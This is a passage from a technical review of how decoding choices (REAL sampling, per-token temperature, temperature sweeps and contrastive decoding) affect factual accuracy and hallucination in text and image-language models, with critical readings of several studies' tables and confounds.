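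They call the original rule a heuristic and doubt that it would work for some other languages or for computer code. But multiplying the REAL threshold by the factual-nucleus schedule often gave better results than REAL sampling alone. Position may therefore provide some information that the predictor misses, although the comparison also favors early randomness because it adds diversity with little loss of factuality.

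The predicted risk is a weak signal for detecting errors. Chang and colleagues trained a classifier to separate true from false text on three datasets. Adding the predicted risk to the model's perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under the model) raised the average score only from 0.444 to 0.454.

They also prove that, with a perfect estimate and their caution constant set to 1, REAL sampling excludes every false token. They assume that the model's top tokens are true and have the right relative probabilities, which amounts to assuming that sampling noise is the only problem. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a question on which the model ranks Gayle Forman above Nicholas Sparks.

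### REAL sampling with contrastive decoding

Chang and colleagues report that combining REAL sampling with contrastive decoding produces more factual text than greedy decoding and more diverse text than top-p sampling with p = 0.5. REAL sampling first removes unlikely tokens. The combined method then scores the remaining tokens by how much more likely they are under Pythia 6.9B than under a 70-million-parameter model from the same family, and samples according to those scores.

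The claim about greedy decoding is based on automatic scores, but the human ratings help show which part of the combination improves accuracy. Chang and colleagues tuned every method to a similar level of diversity, and two crowdworkers rated the outputs for each of the 100 prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each method's output was more factual; the rest were ties.

| Comparison | First more factual | Second more factual |
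|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding vs top-p | 31% | 19.5% |
| Contrastive decoding vs REAL | 31% | 22.5% |
| Combination vs REAL | 30% | 22.5% |
| Combination vs contrastive decoding | 23.5% | 23% |
| Combination vs top-p | 35.5% | 21.5% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that contrastive decoding accounts for most of the accuracy gain. Adding it to REAL sampling led to 60 wins and 45 losses, while adding REAL sampling to contrastive decoding led to 47 wins and 46 losses.

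In the automatic tests, combining REAL sampling with contrastive decoding did clearly better than contrastive decoding alone across the range of accuracy and diversity. REAL sampling may contribute by preserving variety at a given level of accuracy. The win over greedy decoding is therefore weak evidence that well-placed randomness can work better than none.

### Lower temperature at factual words

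Luo and colleagues change the temperature from token to token. Their method, Dynamic Focus Decoding, computes a next-token distribution at every layer of the model and measures how far each one is from the final distribution. A large average difference, K, suggests that the later layers contribute a lot to the choice, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that the step depends on factual knowledge. The temperature then falls as K rises:

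$$T_t = T_0 \cdot 2^{-K_t/\sigma}$$

The constant σ is the increase in K that halves the temperature, and T₀ is set so that the temperature equals 1 when K has its average value.

In their example sentence about Isaac Newton, the difference between the lowest layer and the final one is 10.9 for "Isaac" and 11.6 for "Newton", but 6.7 for "Sir" and 7.2 for "he". "Isaac" and "Newton" are the second and third words, where factual-nucleus sampling would still allow a wide choice. However, a large difference doesn't always mark a fact, since it is 10.8 for "of" in "the laws of motion".

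The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions from StrategyQA, which require several steps of reasoning. Variety is the percentage of distinct word pairs. Locally typical sampling, in the last row, keeps tokens that are about as probable as the model's overall uncertainty would suggest.

| Sampling method | Accuracy, fixed T = 1 | Accuracy, varying T | Variety, fixed T = 1 | Variety, varying T |
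|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 63.5% | 64.8% | 79.4 | 82.8 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 63.5% | 67.2% | 75.3 | 78.6 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 65.4% | 68.6% | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| Locally typical | 65.0% | 68.4% | 74.1 | 76.2 |

A gain of three points amounts to only about 16 questions, but accuracy rose with all four methods. It also rose with locally typical sampling on Llama models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. On continuations of Wikipedia articles, the FActScore for top-p sampling rose from 47.3 to 48.5.

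Because variety rose along with accuracy, a general reduction in randomness is unlikely to explain the gain. This result is therefore better evidence than the factual-nucleus results that where randomness is applied matters, though it supports choosing those places by content, not position. A useful control would apply the same temperatures to the same text in shuffled order. Luo and colleagues report no results for greedy decoding in these tests, so there might be no gain over that baseline.

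With top-p sampling on StrategyQA, DoLa reached 66.7% accuracy, Dynamic Focus Decoding 68.6%, and the two together 69.2%. Both methods use differences between layers, but Dynamic Focus Decoding uses them only to set the temperature and never changes the ranking of tokens. Information from the layers can evidently improve accuracy without moving a lower-ranked answer to the top.

### Errors that begin early

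A sentence can become hard to finish truthfully before it contains anything false. After writing "Samuel Witwer's father is", the model has to make a claim about a man it may have learned nothing about, but it can finish "Samuel Witwer is" with a fact it has probably learned.

Suppose that greedy decoding completes the first opening truthfully 10% of the time and the second 90% of the time. If the model always chooses the second opening, 10% of its sentences are false. If it draws the opening at random and gets the first one 40% of the time, 42% are false. The false words all appear at the end of the sentence, where decoding is already greedy, so removing late randomness would not prevent any of these errors. The extra errors come from the random choice of opening, which is where factual-nucleus sampling is most random.

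The first false statement can also lead to others. *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of false statements in answers from chat models released up to 2023, reports that generating text token by token makes models commit too strongly to earlier mistakes, which is called hallucination snowballing. An early random error then does more harm than a late one, because more text follows it.

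A random opening can also help if the greedy one leads to a subject the model knows poorly. Li and colleagues found that decoding methods designed for diversity produced more false statements in professional fields, while greedy decoding did worse in open-ended ones. They do not attribute this difference to sentence openings, but it suggests that less randomness is not always safer.

The direct test would therefore have to find the word that caused an error as well as the first false word. One way is to stop after each token, complete the sentence many times from there, and record the share of completions that are true. If the share falls from 90% to 10% when the model adds "father", the error began with that word, even though "Lutheran" is the first false word.

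## How much does temperature change factual accuracy?

Varying the temperature tests the sampling-noise explanation more directly than a changing nucleus does, because one number sets the randomness at every step. If noise caused most factual errors, accuracy should rise steeply as the temperature falls to 0. Two studies found that higher temperatures substantially reduced accuracy, mostly in small or older models. More recent studies, mainly of larger models, found little difference between T = 0 and T = 1.

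### The effect on a one-token answer

Dividing a token's logit u by T turns exp(u) into exp(u/T), which is exp(u) raised to the power 1/T. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old one raised to that power:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_w p(w)^{1/T}}$$

At T = 0.5 the power is 2. Squaring the three answer probabilities in the two-question example (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. The probability of the correct answer to question A rises from 50% to 0.25/0.38, or about 66%. The correct answer to question B starts in second place, and its probability falls from 30% to 0.09/0.38, or about 24%.

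| Temperature | Question A | Question B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 36.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 44.7% |
| 0.2 | 91.9% | 7.1% | 49.5% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Lowering the temperature always improves accuracy when the correct answer is the most probable one. If a wrong answer is the most probable, lowering the temperature can help at first but eventually hurts. Suppose that at T = 1 the correct answer has a probability of 30%, one wrong answer has 35%, and 35 others have 1% each. At T = 0.5 the correct answer rises to 42%, because the 35 unlikely answers almost disappear. It falls to 18% at T = 0.1 and never appears at T = 0. The best temperature for a question like this is between 0 and 1.

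Temperatures above 1 can do far more damage, because a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. Suppose the correct token has probability 0.9 and 10,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. Cooling to T = 0.5 raises the correct token's probability to almost 100%. Heating to T = 1.5 cuts it to 17%, and T = 2 cuts it to 3%. If the decoding method first discards all but the 20 most probable tokens, the correct token still has a 94% chance at T = 2. The results of a temperature sweep can therefore depend heavily on how far it goes and whether the method also removes unlikely tokens.

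### Cooling tokens and cooling answers

Decoding software normally applies temperature to each token separately. For an answer of several tokens, this differs from applying it to the probabilities of whole answers. If y is an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the two rules are

$$P_{\text{token}}(y) = \prod_t \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{1/T}}{\sum_w p(w \mid y_{<t})^{1/T}}, \qquad P_{\text{answer}}(y) = \frac{P(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} P(y')^{1/T}}$$

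Both rules have the same numerator, but the whole-answer rule divides it by the same number for every answer, while the per-token rule divides it by a number that depends on the earlier tokens. Below T = 1, that number is smaller where the next token is less certain, so per-token cooling favours answers that pass through uncertain steps, compared with the whole-answer rule.

In the earlier example, "New" has probability 0.4, split evenly between "New York" and "New Orleans", and "Boston" has 0.35. Suppose "Chicago" has the remaining 0.25. Boston is then the most probable answer, and applying a temperature of T = 0.5 to whole answers raises its probability from 35% to 46%. Applying the same temperature to each token raises it only to 35.5%, because "New" is still the most probable first token. At T = 0, the whole-answer method always gives Boston, while the per-token method never does. A temperature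 sweep can therefore understate how often the correct answer is the most probable one, although Gekhman and colleagues found only a small difference of this kind for short answers.

Length also matters because each token is a separate random draw that can go wrong. If each token of a correct name has a 95% chance of being drawn, a six-token name comes out right 74% of the time.

### Large losses in small and older models

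Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, measured how high the sampling temperature can go before a model stops answering correctly. They tested five instruction-tuned models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, two Meta Llama models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two Alibaba Qwen 2.5 models (3 and 14 billion). For each model, they took 1,000 questions it had answered correctly at temperature 0 from each of three closed-book datasets. They then asked each question ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2.

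Accuracy fell steadily for every model on every dataset. The Llama models lost the most, over 60% in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and the larger Qwen model declined less.

The selection of questions makes these losses look larger than they would on an ordinary test. Every model starts at 100%, so accuracy can only fall, and the sample leaves out questions that greedy decoding gets wrong but a random draw might get right. In the two-question example, the same selection would keep question A and drop question B. Moving from greedy decoding to T = 1 would then lower accuracy by 50 points, compared with 10 points for the two questions together.

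The five-token limit on answers may also have added to the losses. A model that begins with "The answer to this question" reaches the limit before it gives an answer, and the response is scored as a factual error. Such openings are presumably more common at high temperatures.

Fastowski and colleagues call the first temperature at which fewer than half of the ten answers are correct the breaking temperature. They combine it with H, the model's uncertainty about the answer at T = 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, in a robustness score:

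$$f = (1-H)(t_b+1) - \frac{H}{t_b+1}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{f+1}{f+2}$$

Here t_b is the breaking temperature. An answer that never breaks in the tested range scores 1, and one that does break scores at most 0.8, when H = 0 and t_b = 2. The averages therefore show roughly how many answers survived. The larger Qwen model averaged 0.935, which is possible only if at least two thirds of its answers never broke, even at T = 2. By the same calculation, at least 61% of GPT-4o-mini's answers survived. The smaller Llama model averaged 0.761, which is possible even if all its answers broke. So even in the study with the steepest losses, most of the facts that the two strongest models got right under greedy decoding survived every temperature tested.

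Robustness also varied with the kind of fact, with answers about numbers and places the most robust and names of people the least. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that names take more tokens, which gives the model more chances to go wrong. This fits the calculation for a six-token name, but they did not vary length independently of the kind of fact.

In an older experiment, *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) wrote 95 questions with several correct answers each, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. They had models complete a list of 25 items for each question, although none had more than 15 correct answers, and counted each item as correct, false or a repetition of an earlier one.

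Raising the temperature of Pythia-12B, a base model from 2023, reduced repetition but produced more false items and fewer correct ones. Other models showed the same trend, as did top-p sampling. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that random draws sometimes skip correct items in which the model has little confidence.

False items increased partly because of the format. The models had to list 25 items, and once the correct answers run out, anything that isn't a repetition is false. The fall in correct items is better evidence of sampling noise. Higher temperature also reduced repetition, which left more places on the list for correct items that greedy decoding had missed, but the models still lost more correct items than they gained.

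### Little change between T = 0 and T = 1

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test of closed-book recall. Its benchmark, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions about obscure details on which reliable sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The prompt instructs the model to give every value it recalls, or to state that it recalls none. Recall is complete if the answer contains all the accepted values and no wrong one, and failed if it contains no accepted value or any wrong one.

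Pan and colleagues ran four open-weight models at both temperatures and kept all other settings the same.

| Model | Complete, T = 1 | Complete, T = 0 | Failed, T = 1 | Failed, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 16.0% | 15.8% | 27.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.7% | 20.9% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.7% | 22.5% | 24.4% | 23.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.8% | 11.3% | 29.5% | 30.4% |

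Complete recall changed by less than half a point in every model, and no change was statistically significant. Failed recall is closer to an ordinary error rate, since one accepted value is enough to avoid it. Greedy decoding reduced failed recall in three models, by 1.4 points at most, and increased it in Gemma.

The sampling settings may have hidden some of temperature's effect. The study's standard settings for the Qwen and Gemma models combine T = 1 with top-p and top-k limits, which apparently stayed in place. These limits would have removed many of the unlikely tokens that make sampling risky. But results also changed little for GPT-OSS-120B, whose settings use a top-p of 1, which removes nothing. The limits therefore cannot fully explain the small changes, though this is only one model.

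In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for long answers. Their benchmark uses three-turn conversations that ask for cited answers about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Outside programming, an automatic judge checks individual claims against the cited sources and counts a claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it. For programming, it checks the whole response for invented packages and functions.

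Changing the temperature barely changed the average hallucination rates of two models from late 2025, both tested without web search. GLM-4.7, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Z.ai, averaged 77.1%, 77.2% and 77.5% at T = 0, 0.6 and 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% at T = 0 and 59.6% at T = 1. Rates for single subjects varied more, but they didn't consistently rise or fall with temperature. On legal cases, GLM-4.7's hallucination rate was 67.7% at T = 0, 64.6% at T = 0.6 and 69.4% at T = 1.

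A true claim with an invented citation counts as a hallucination, so these rates don't measure false belief alone. But a citation contains facts (names, a year, a case number) that random sampling could get wrong, so the test should have been sensitive to sampling noise.

Outsiders cannot easily make this comparison for some commercial models. Fan and colleagues could not set the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. They left Gemini 3 at T = 1 because Google warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance.

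### Answering from a supplied document

When the prompt contains a document with the answer, the model has to find and copy a fact rather than recall it. Temperature could affect copying and recall differently, so results from one are weak evidence about the other.

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models on documents generated from a database of invented facts. Some questions could be answered from one document, some required combining several, and others asked about things the documents never mentioned. Roig ran the tests at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 (60%) combinations of model, document length and hardware.

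Roig concludes that T = 0 is not a safe default, since a higher temperature did better in the other 40%. But T = 0 was one of four settings, so it would come first in only about a quarter of the combinations if temperature made no difference. The same applies to Roig's finding that higher temperatures reduced fabrication (made-up answers to questions about missing information) in 53% of combinations. T = 0 was still the best single setting in 42 of the 90, while the other three averaged 16 each.

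Temperature mostly made little difference to accuracy. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about two points. Some of that gap is chance, because four noisy scores would differ even if temperature had no effect. Even at T = 0, one Qwen model fabricated answers to 24.0% of the relevant questions on one server and 21.6% on another of the same type. Greedy decoding is deterministic in theory, but tiny numerical differences between runs can presumably change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

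Greedy decoding also made models up to 48 times as likely to get stuck in endless loops as they were at T = 1. A loop can prevent a model from giving an answer it would otherwise have given. Higher temperatures may therefore have scored better in some cases because they produced fewer loops, without changing how the model ranks facts.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the temperature range. Fastowski and colleagues went up to T = 2, while the three studies from 2026 stopped at T = 1. The loss of over 60% covers the whole range up to T = 2, so it does not conflict with a difference of one point between T = 0 and T = 1. Accuracy fell step by step as the temperature rose, which is direct experimental evidence that the range matters. The choice of questions also matters, since only Fastowski and colleagues began with answers that were all correct.

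These differences in method do not explain everything. Gekhman and colleagues did not select questions this way, yet their small models showed an eight-point gap between greedy decoding and sampling at T = 1.

Model size is a plausible reason, and researchers have partly tested it. In the study by Fastowski and colleagues, the larger model was more robust within both the Llama and Qwen families, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher on robustness (0.855) than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model (0.812). In the document study, the median gap between best and worst temperatures was about two points, but the gap was 7.9 points for Llama 3.1 405B and 8.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Training therefore seems to matter as well as size.

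Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, may change how much temperature affects accuracy, but this is mostly conjecture. Shi and colleagues measured lower entropy in a chat model than in its base version, which suggests that the chat model would gain less from a lower temperature. A fair test would ask both versions the same questions at the same temperatures. Post-training is clearly not enough to protect accuracy at high temperatures, since all the models that Fastowski and colleagues tested had been through it.

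The evidence on answer length is indirect. Names were less robust than numbers, and long lists lost correct items, but names also differ from numbers in ways unrelated to length. The accuracy of HalluHard's long answers hardly changed with temperature, so length alone does not make a model sensitive to sampling noise.

Reasoning before the answer might reduce the effect of temperature by giving the model several chances to recall the same fact. If each draw is right 80% of the time, the majority of five independent draws is right 94% of the time. A model that writes out several recollections and picks the most frequent one could therefore come close to its greedy answer even at T = 1. This is also conjecture. Recollections within one chain of reasoning are not independent, because each depends on the text before it, so an early mistake could influence all the later recollections. Pan and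 colleagues kept the reasoning settings fixed when they changed the temperature, so their experiment cannot show whether reasoning made the models less sensitive to temperature. Testing this would require running both temperatures with reasoning on and off.

### What equal scores imply

At T = 0, Gemma-4-31B failed on 30.4% of the ElephantBench questions, and 60.0% of Claude Opus 4.5's checked output on HalluHard was hallucinated. Sampling noise explains none of these errors. Both error rates were about the same at T = 1, so removing the randomness did not reduce either model's total errors.

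Sampling could in principle have caused many of the errors at T = 1 even though the total scores are equal, because greedy decoding and sampling can get different questions wrong. Suppose a test has three type A questions for every five type B questions. Greedy decoding gets all the A questions right and all the B questions wrong, for a score of 37.5%. Sampling at T = 1 gets half of the A questions and 30% of the B questions right, which is also 37.5%. Sampling noise makes half of the A answers wrong, but lucky draws on the B questions exactly offset those errors.

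Such an exact balance requires the model to be overconfident. In this example, the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.5, but that answer is right only 37.5% of the time. If each answer were right as often as its probability implied, greedy decoding would be correct 50% of the time and sampling only 38% (the sum of the squared probabilities). A well-calibrated model would score equally with both methods only if most of the probability were on one answer or the leading answers were almost tied. For the models in these studies, the simplest explanation is that most answers hardly changed with temperature, but confirming it would require repeated draws on every question.

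Equal scores at two temperatures also don't show whether the model encodes the answers it gets wrong. A missing fact would produce errors at both temperatures, and so would a fact that the model encodes but ranks far below a wrong answer. Experiments with reasoning provide some evidence that both occur. In the ElephantBench study, more reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's complete recall by 12.9 points, while changing the temperature moved it by 0.2. The model could evidently produce many accepted values that it left out with less reasoning. Some of those gains may come from working out an answer or checking for a second account, rather than from a suppressed fact overtaking a wrong one. Reasoning also slightly lowered complete recall in the two smallest Qwen3.5 models.

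A model with equal scores at the two ends might also do better at an intermediate temperature, as in the example where the correct answer was a close second. GLM-4.7 showed no sign of this, since its hallucination rate at T = 0.6 was almost the same as at 0 and 1. If a new decoding method improved accuracy by several points on a model this insensitive to temperature, a general reduction in randomness probably wouldn't explain the gain.

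## Can a contrastive method gain merely by making sampling greedier?

Contrastive methods can move a lower-ranked token to the top, so they are the obvious candidates for surfacing suppressed knowledge. Most also contain a plausibility cutoff, which makes sampling less random. The cutoff alone could therefore produce a gain over ordinary sampling. Two studies of models that answer questions about images found that the cutoff produced much of the gain and that contrastive sampling rarely beat plain greedy decoding.

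### The contrastive score

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, compared a large model, the expert (E), with a small one, the amateur (A). A token's score is the difference between its two log-probabilities, and only tokens that pass the cutoff receive a score:

$$s(v) = \log p_E(v) - \log p_A(v) \quad \text{if } p_E(v) \ge \alpha \max_w p_E(w)$$

They set α to 0.1, the threshold that DoLa also uses.

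Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones, so the subtraction penalises both faults. In one example about Barack Obama's birth, the expert is most likely to repeat "Hawaii" or "Honolulu" and gives "1961" a probability of only 0.1. The subtraction ranks "1961" above them, but this corrects a repetition rather than a false answer.

Without the cutoff, the score can favor implausible tokens and undervalue obvious ones. In the same example, the expert gives the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of about three in a billion, but it gets the highest score because the amateur's probability is tens of thousands of times lower. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is close to zero. The cutoff removes "NetMessage" and leaves "orn" as the only candidate. When Li and colleagues removed the cutoff, a measure of similarity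 to human text fell from 0.92 to 0.01, where the maximum is 1.

The original contrastive decoding paper used beam search to find high-scoring text, so its main method involved no random draws. Many later experiments instead sample from the contrastive distribution, where the cutoff that excludes low-probability tokens also reduces sampling noise.

### From sampling to greedy decoding

Suppose the top token has probability 0.6, the next three have 0.2, 0.1 and 0.04, and 60 others have 0.001 each. The table shows the chance of a correct draw when the cutoff is the only change to ordinary sampling.

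| Cutoff α | Candidates left | Correct token ranked first | Correct token ranked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no cutoff) | 64 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 63.8% | 21.3% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 66.7% | 22.2% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

At α = 1, only the top token remains (barring ties), so decoding is greedy everywhere. At α = 0.1, decoding is greedy only where the top token is more than ten times as probable as the runner-up, which is always true when the top token's probability exceeds 0.91.

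The contrast itself can also make sampling greedier. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a version with an adjustable strength β, which gives the surviving tokens these probabilities:

$$p(v) \propto p_E(v)\left(\frac{p_E(v)}{p_A(v)}\right)^{\beta}$$

If the amateur has no preference among the survivors, p_A is the same for all of them and drops out. That leaves the expert's probability raised to the power 1 + β, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/(1 + β), or 0.5 when β = 1. At that temperature, the chance of drawing the top token in the example with α = 0.1 rises from 66.7% to 87.8%, although the amateur has contributed no information. To detect this effect, an experimenter would have to lower the temperature as well as test the cutoff.

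### Contrastive methods against greedy decoding

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, examined three contrastive methods for models that take images and text. Each method runs the same model a second time on a degraded input and subtracts the result. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, and Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction. Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that received little attention in the early layers. The developers of these methods expected the degraded run to name objects that are not in the image, so that subtracting it would suppress them.

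The main test was POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which have the answer "yes". In one example, the model gives "no", the correct answer, a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling is wrong almost one time in eleven. A cutoff of 0.1 removes any answer less than a tenth as likely as the top one. The threshold here is 9.12%, so "yes" is removed and the model always answers this question correctly. If the split were 90 to 10, "yes" would be above the threshold and the cutoff would have no effect.

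The table shows accuracy for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, on three image collections. Each number is the average over POPE's three question sets, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen.

| Method | COCO | A-OKVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 82.1% | 79.9% | 78.7% |
| Sampling with the cutoff only | 83.8% | 81.6% | 80.1% |
| VCD with sampling | 84.9% | 80.7% | 80.6% |
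| ICD with sampling | 83.8% | 81.6% | 79.7% |
| SID with sampling | 83.7% | 82.2% | 79.9% |
| Greedy | 85.5% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| VCD with greedy choice | 85.6% | 81.6% | 82.8% |
| SID with greedy choice | 85.1% | 83.5% | 83.9% |

Every contrastive method beats ordinary sampling, but the ones that use sampling all do worse than greedy decoding. An evaluator who compared them only with ordinary sampling would report a success on all three collections.

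Yin and colleagues conclude that the cutoff accounts for nearly all of the gains. That holds for ICD and SID but overstates the cutoff's share of VCD's gain. Across three models on GQA, the cutoff alone raised accuracy by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.0 for VCD, 1.2 for SID and 0.9 for ICD. The rest of VCD's gain could come from the contrast's sharpening effect, which they did not test. ICD's results for this model match the cutoff-only results to one decimal place on every COCO and A-OKVQA question set. Either its contrast changed almost no answers or the tables contain a copying error.

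They also write that the cutoff turns sampling into an approximation of greedy decoding. At the setting they used, it closed only half of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding on COCO, 40% on A-OKVQA and 23% on GQA. A partial effect is expected, because on a yes/no question the cutoff does nothing when the more likely answer has a probability between 50% and 90%.

### More "yes" answers

The cutoff never removes the top token, so it cannot explain a gain over greedy decoding. Yet VCD with a greedy choice outscored ordinary greedy decoding on COCO's random question set, 88.6% to 87.1%. Yin and colleagues attribute this gain to a change in how often the model answers "yes".

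A yes/no answer depends on the margin m, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". With β = 1, the contrast replaces m with

$$m' = 2m - m_A$$

where m_A is the margin from the degraded input. If the degraded run is undecided, m_A is zero and the margin doubles, which changes no greedy answer. If the degraded run leans towards "no", m_A is negative and the contrast pushes the answer towards "yes".

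Noise in an image hides objects, so the degraded run leans towards "no". On the COCO set, it answered "yes" to only 28.2% of the questions. Half the answers should be "yes", but the original model also answered "yes" too rarely, at 39.2%. VCD raised the share to 46.4%. On GQA's adversarial set, where the model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time, VCD raised the share to 63.3% and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

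Yin and colleagues tested two crude substitutes for VCD to show that such a gain needs no information about the image. One added a request to answer "yes" if possible. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On the COCO set, the substitutes scored 87.6% and 89.6%, respectively, compared with 88.6% for VCD.

This experiment shows that a higher POPE score is poor evidence of fewer hallucinations. A matching score does not prove that VCD works the same way as the substitutes, and proving that requires looking at individual answers.

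### The shift, layer by layer

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to LLaVA-v1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images. This technique passes each layer's activations through the model's output head to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there. The contrastive shift at a layer is the margin on the clean input minus the margin on the degraded one.

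They focused on the questions the model answered "yes". About 3,450 of these answers were correct and about 260 were hallucinations. A useful shift would push the hallucinated answers towards "no" more strongly than the correct ones. Their selectivity measure is the chance that this happens for a random pair of one hallucinated and one correct answer, where 0.5 means the shift is unrelated to hallucination. The last two columns compare each method's accuracy on all the questions with the accuracy from adding its average shift to every question.

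| Method | Selectivity | Mean shift, hallucinated | Mean shift, correct | Accuracy | Accuracy with the average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 85.9% | 86.4% |

VCD's selectivity is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and it pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes". The model did have the relevant information, since a probe could tell from layer 8 onwards whether the object was in the image. But the shift stayed close to zero until after layer 12 and peaked at layer 19. Bendre and colleagues suggest that much of this information cancels in the subtraction because the degraded run also encodes whether the object is present.

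The test could have detected a useful shift. An artificial shift, built from a probe to target hallucinations, reached a selectivity of about 0.89. The smallest targeted component that the test could detect was 9 to 24 times smaller than the methods' actual shifts.

Bendre and colleagues' statement that the correction is unrelated to hallucination at every layer fits VCD, but ICD and SID scored clearly above chance at the final layer. Bendre and colleagues call the relationship too weak to be useful, partly because hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in these shifts. But only 7% of the "yes" answers were hallucinations, so even if the average shifts for hallucinated and correct answers differed by a full standard deviation, hallucination would explain only about 6% of the variation.

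ICD's shift is too small to matter, since the typical margin was 3.16. SID's is harder to dismiss, because it favoured correct answers over hallucinated ones by 1.5 units. But adding SID's average shift to every question gave higher accuracy than SID itself, and the best constant gave 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding. Comparing SID plus a tuned constant with the constant alone would settle the matter, but Bendre and colleagues do not report that comparison.

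### Free-form captions

The balance of yes and no answers can't affect the score when a model describes an image in its own words. Bendre and colleagues had three models caption 500 COCO images and measured the share of captions that named at least one object not in the image. All the methods in the table that use a cutoff set it to 0.1.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
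| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the cutoff only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding made the fewest errors with all three models. With the newer two, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the cutoff alone achieved over 90% of greedy decoding's improvement, and adding a contrast cancelled most or all of that improvement. These models may concentrate probability on fewer tokens, so that a cutoff of 0.1 more often leaves a single candidate.

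SID on LLaVA is the exception, with a slightly lower error than the cutoff alone. It was also the only clear case in which, among the ten most likely tokens at each step, the contrast tended to raise the scores of objects that were present and lower the scores of absent ones. But the difference in captions is 1.6 points, and a single score near 50% on 500 images has a standard error of about two points.

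As a further control, Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrastive adjustment with random numbers of similar size and kept the cutoff. The error on LLaVA was 51.4% with noise matched to VCD and 51.5% with noise matched to SID, so the noise did at least as well as either method. They do not make clear whether each token received its own random number. If all tokens at a step received the same number, the noise would not change their probabilities, and the control would only repeat the test of the cutoff alone.

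The cutoff does not always account for most of the gain. On 60 open-ended questions about images, which a language model graded, LLaVA scored 56.1 with sampling, 56.7 with the cutoff and 62.1 with greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues also compared the wording of the answers. With the cutoff at α = 0.1, the model's text shared more vocabulary with its greedy answer than with an ordinary sample, but so did text sampled without the cutoff. Adding the cutoff raised the overlap with the greedy answer only from 0.34 to 0.41, compared with 0.97 at α = 1.

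The developers of VCD, ICD and SID do not appear to have published a reply to either study. *CONCOR* (2026), a newer benchmark, supports part of the criticism. It measures how far a contrast widens the gap between the true object and a hallucinated one, and concludes that decoding constraints and response biases can distort the usual evaluations. It also reports that the methods differ substantially in how they make corrections, so a result for VCD may not apply to the others.

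### Text-only models

Neither study of image models tested recall of facts from memory. The image contained the evidence for the right answer, so the task was closer to reading a supplied document than to closed-book question answering. A contrastive method that doesn't help a model detect that a chair is missing from an image might still raise the probability of the correct name for a capital city. The finding about yes/no answers also doesn't carry over directly to questions whose answer is a name or a date.

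The cutoff, however, works the same way on text. In the StrategyQA test by Luo and colleagues, adding DoLa to top-p sampling raised accuracy by 1.3 points, but DoLa's cutoff alone could explain that gain.

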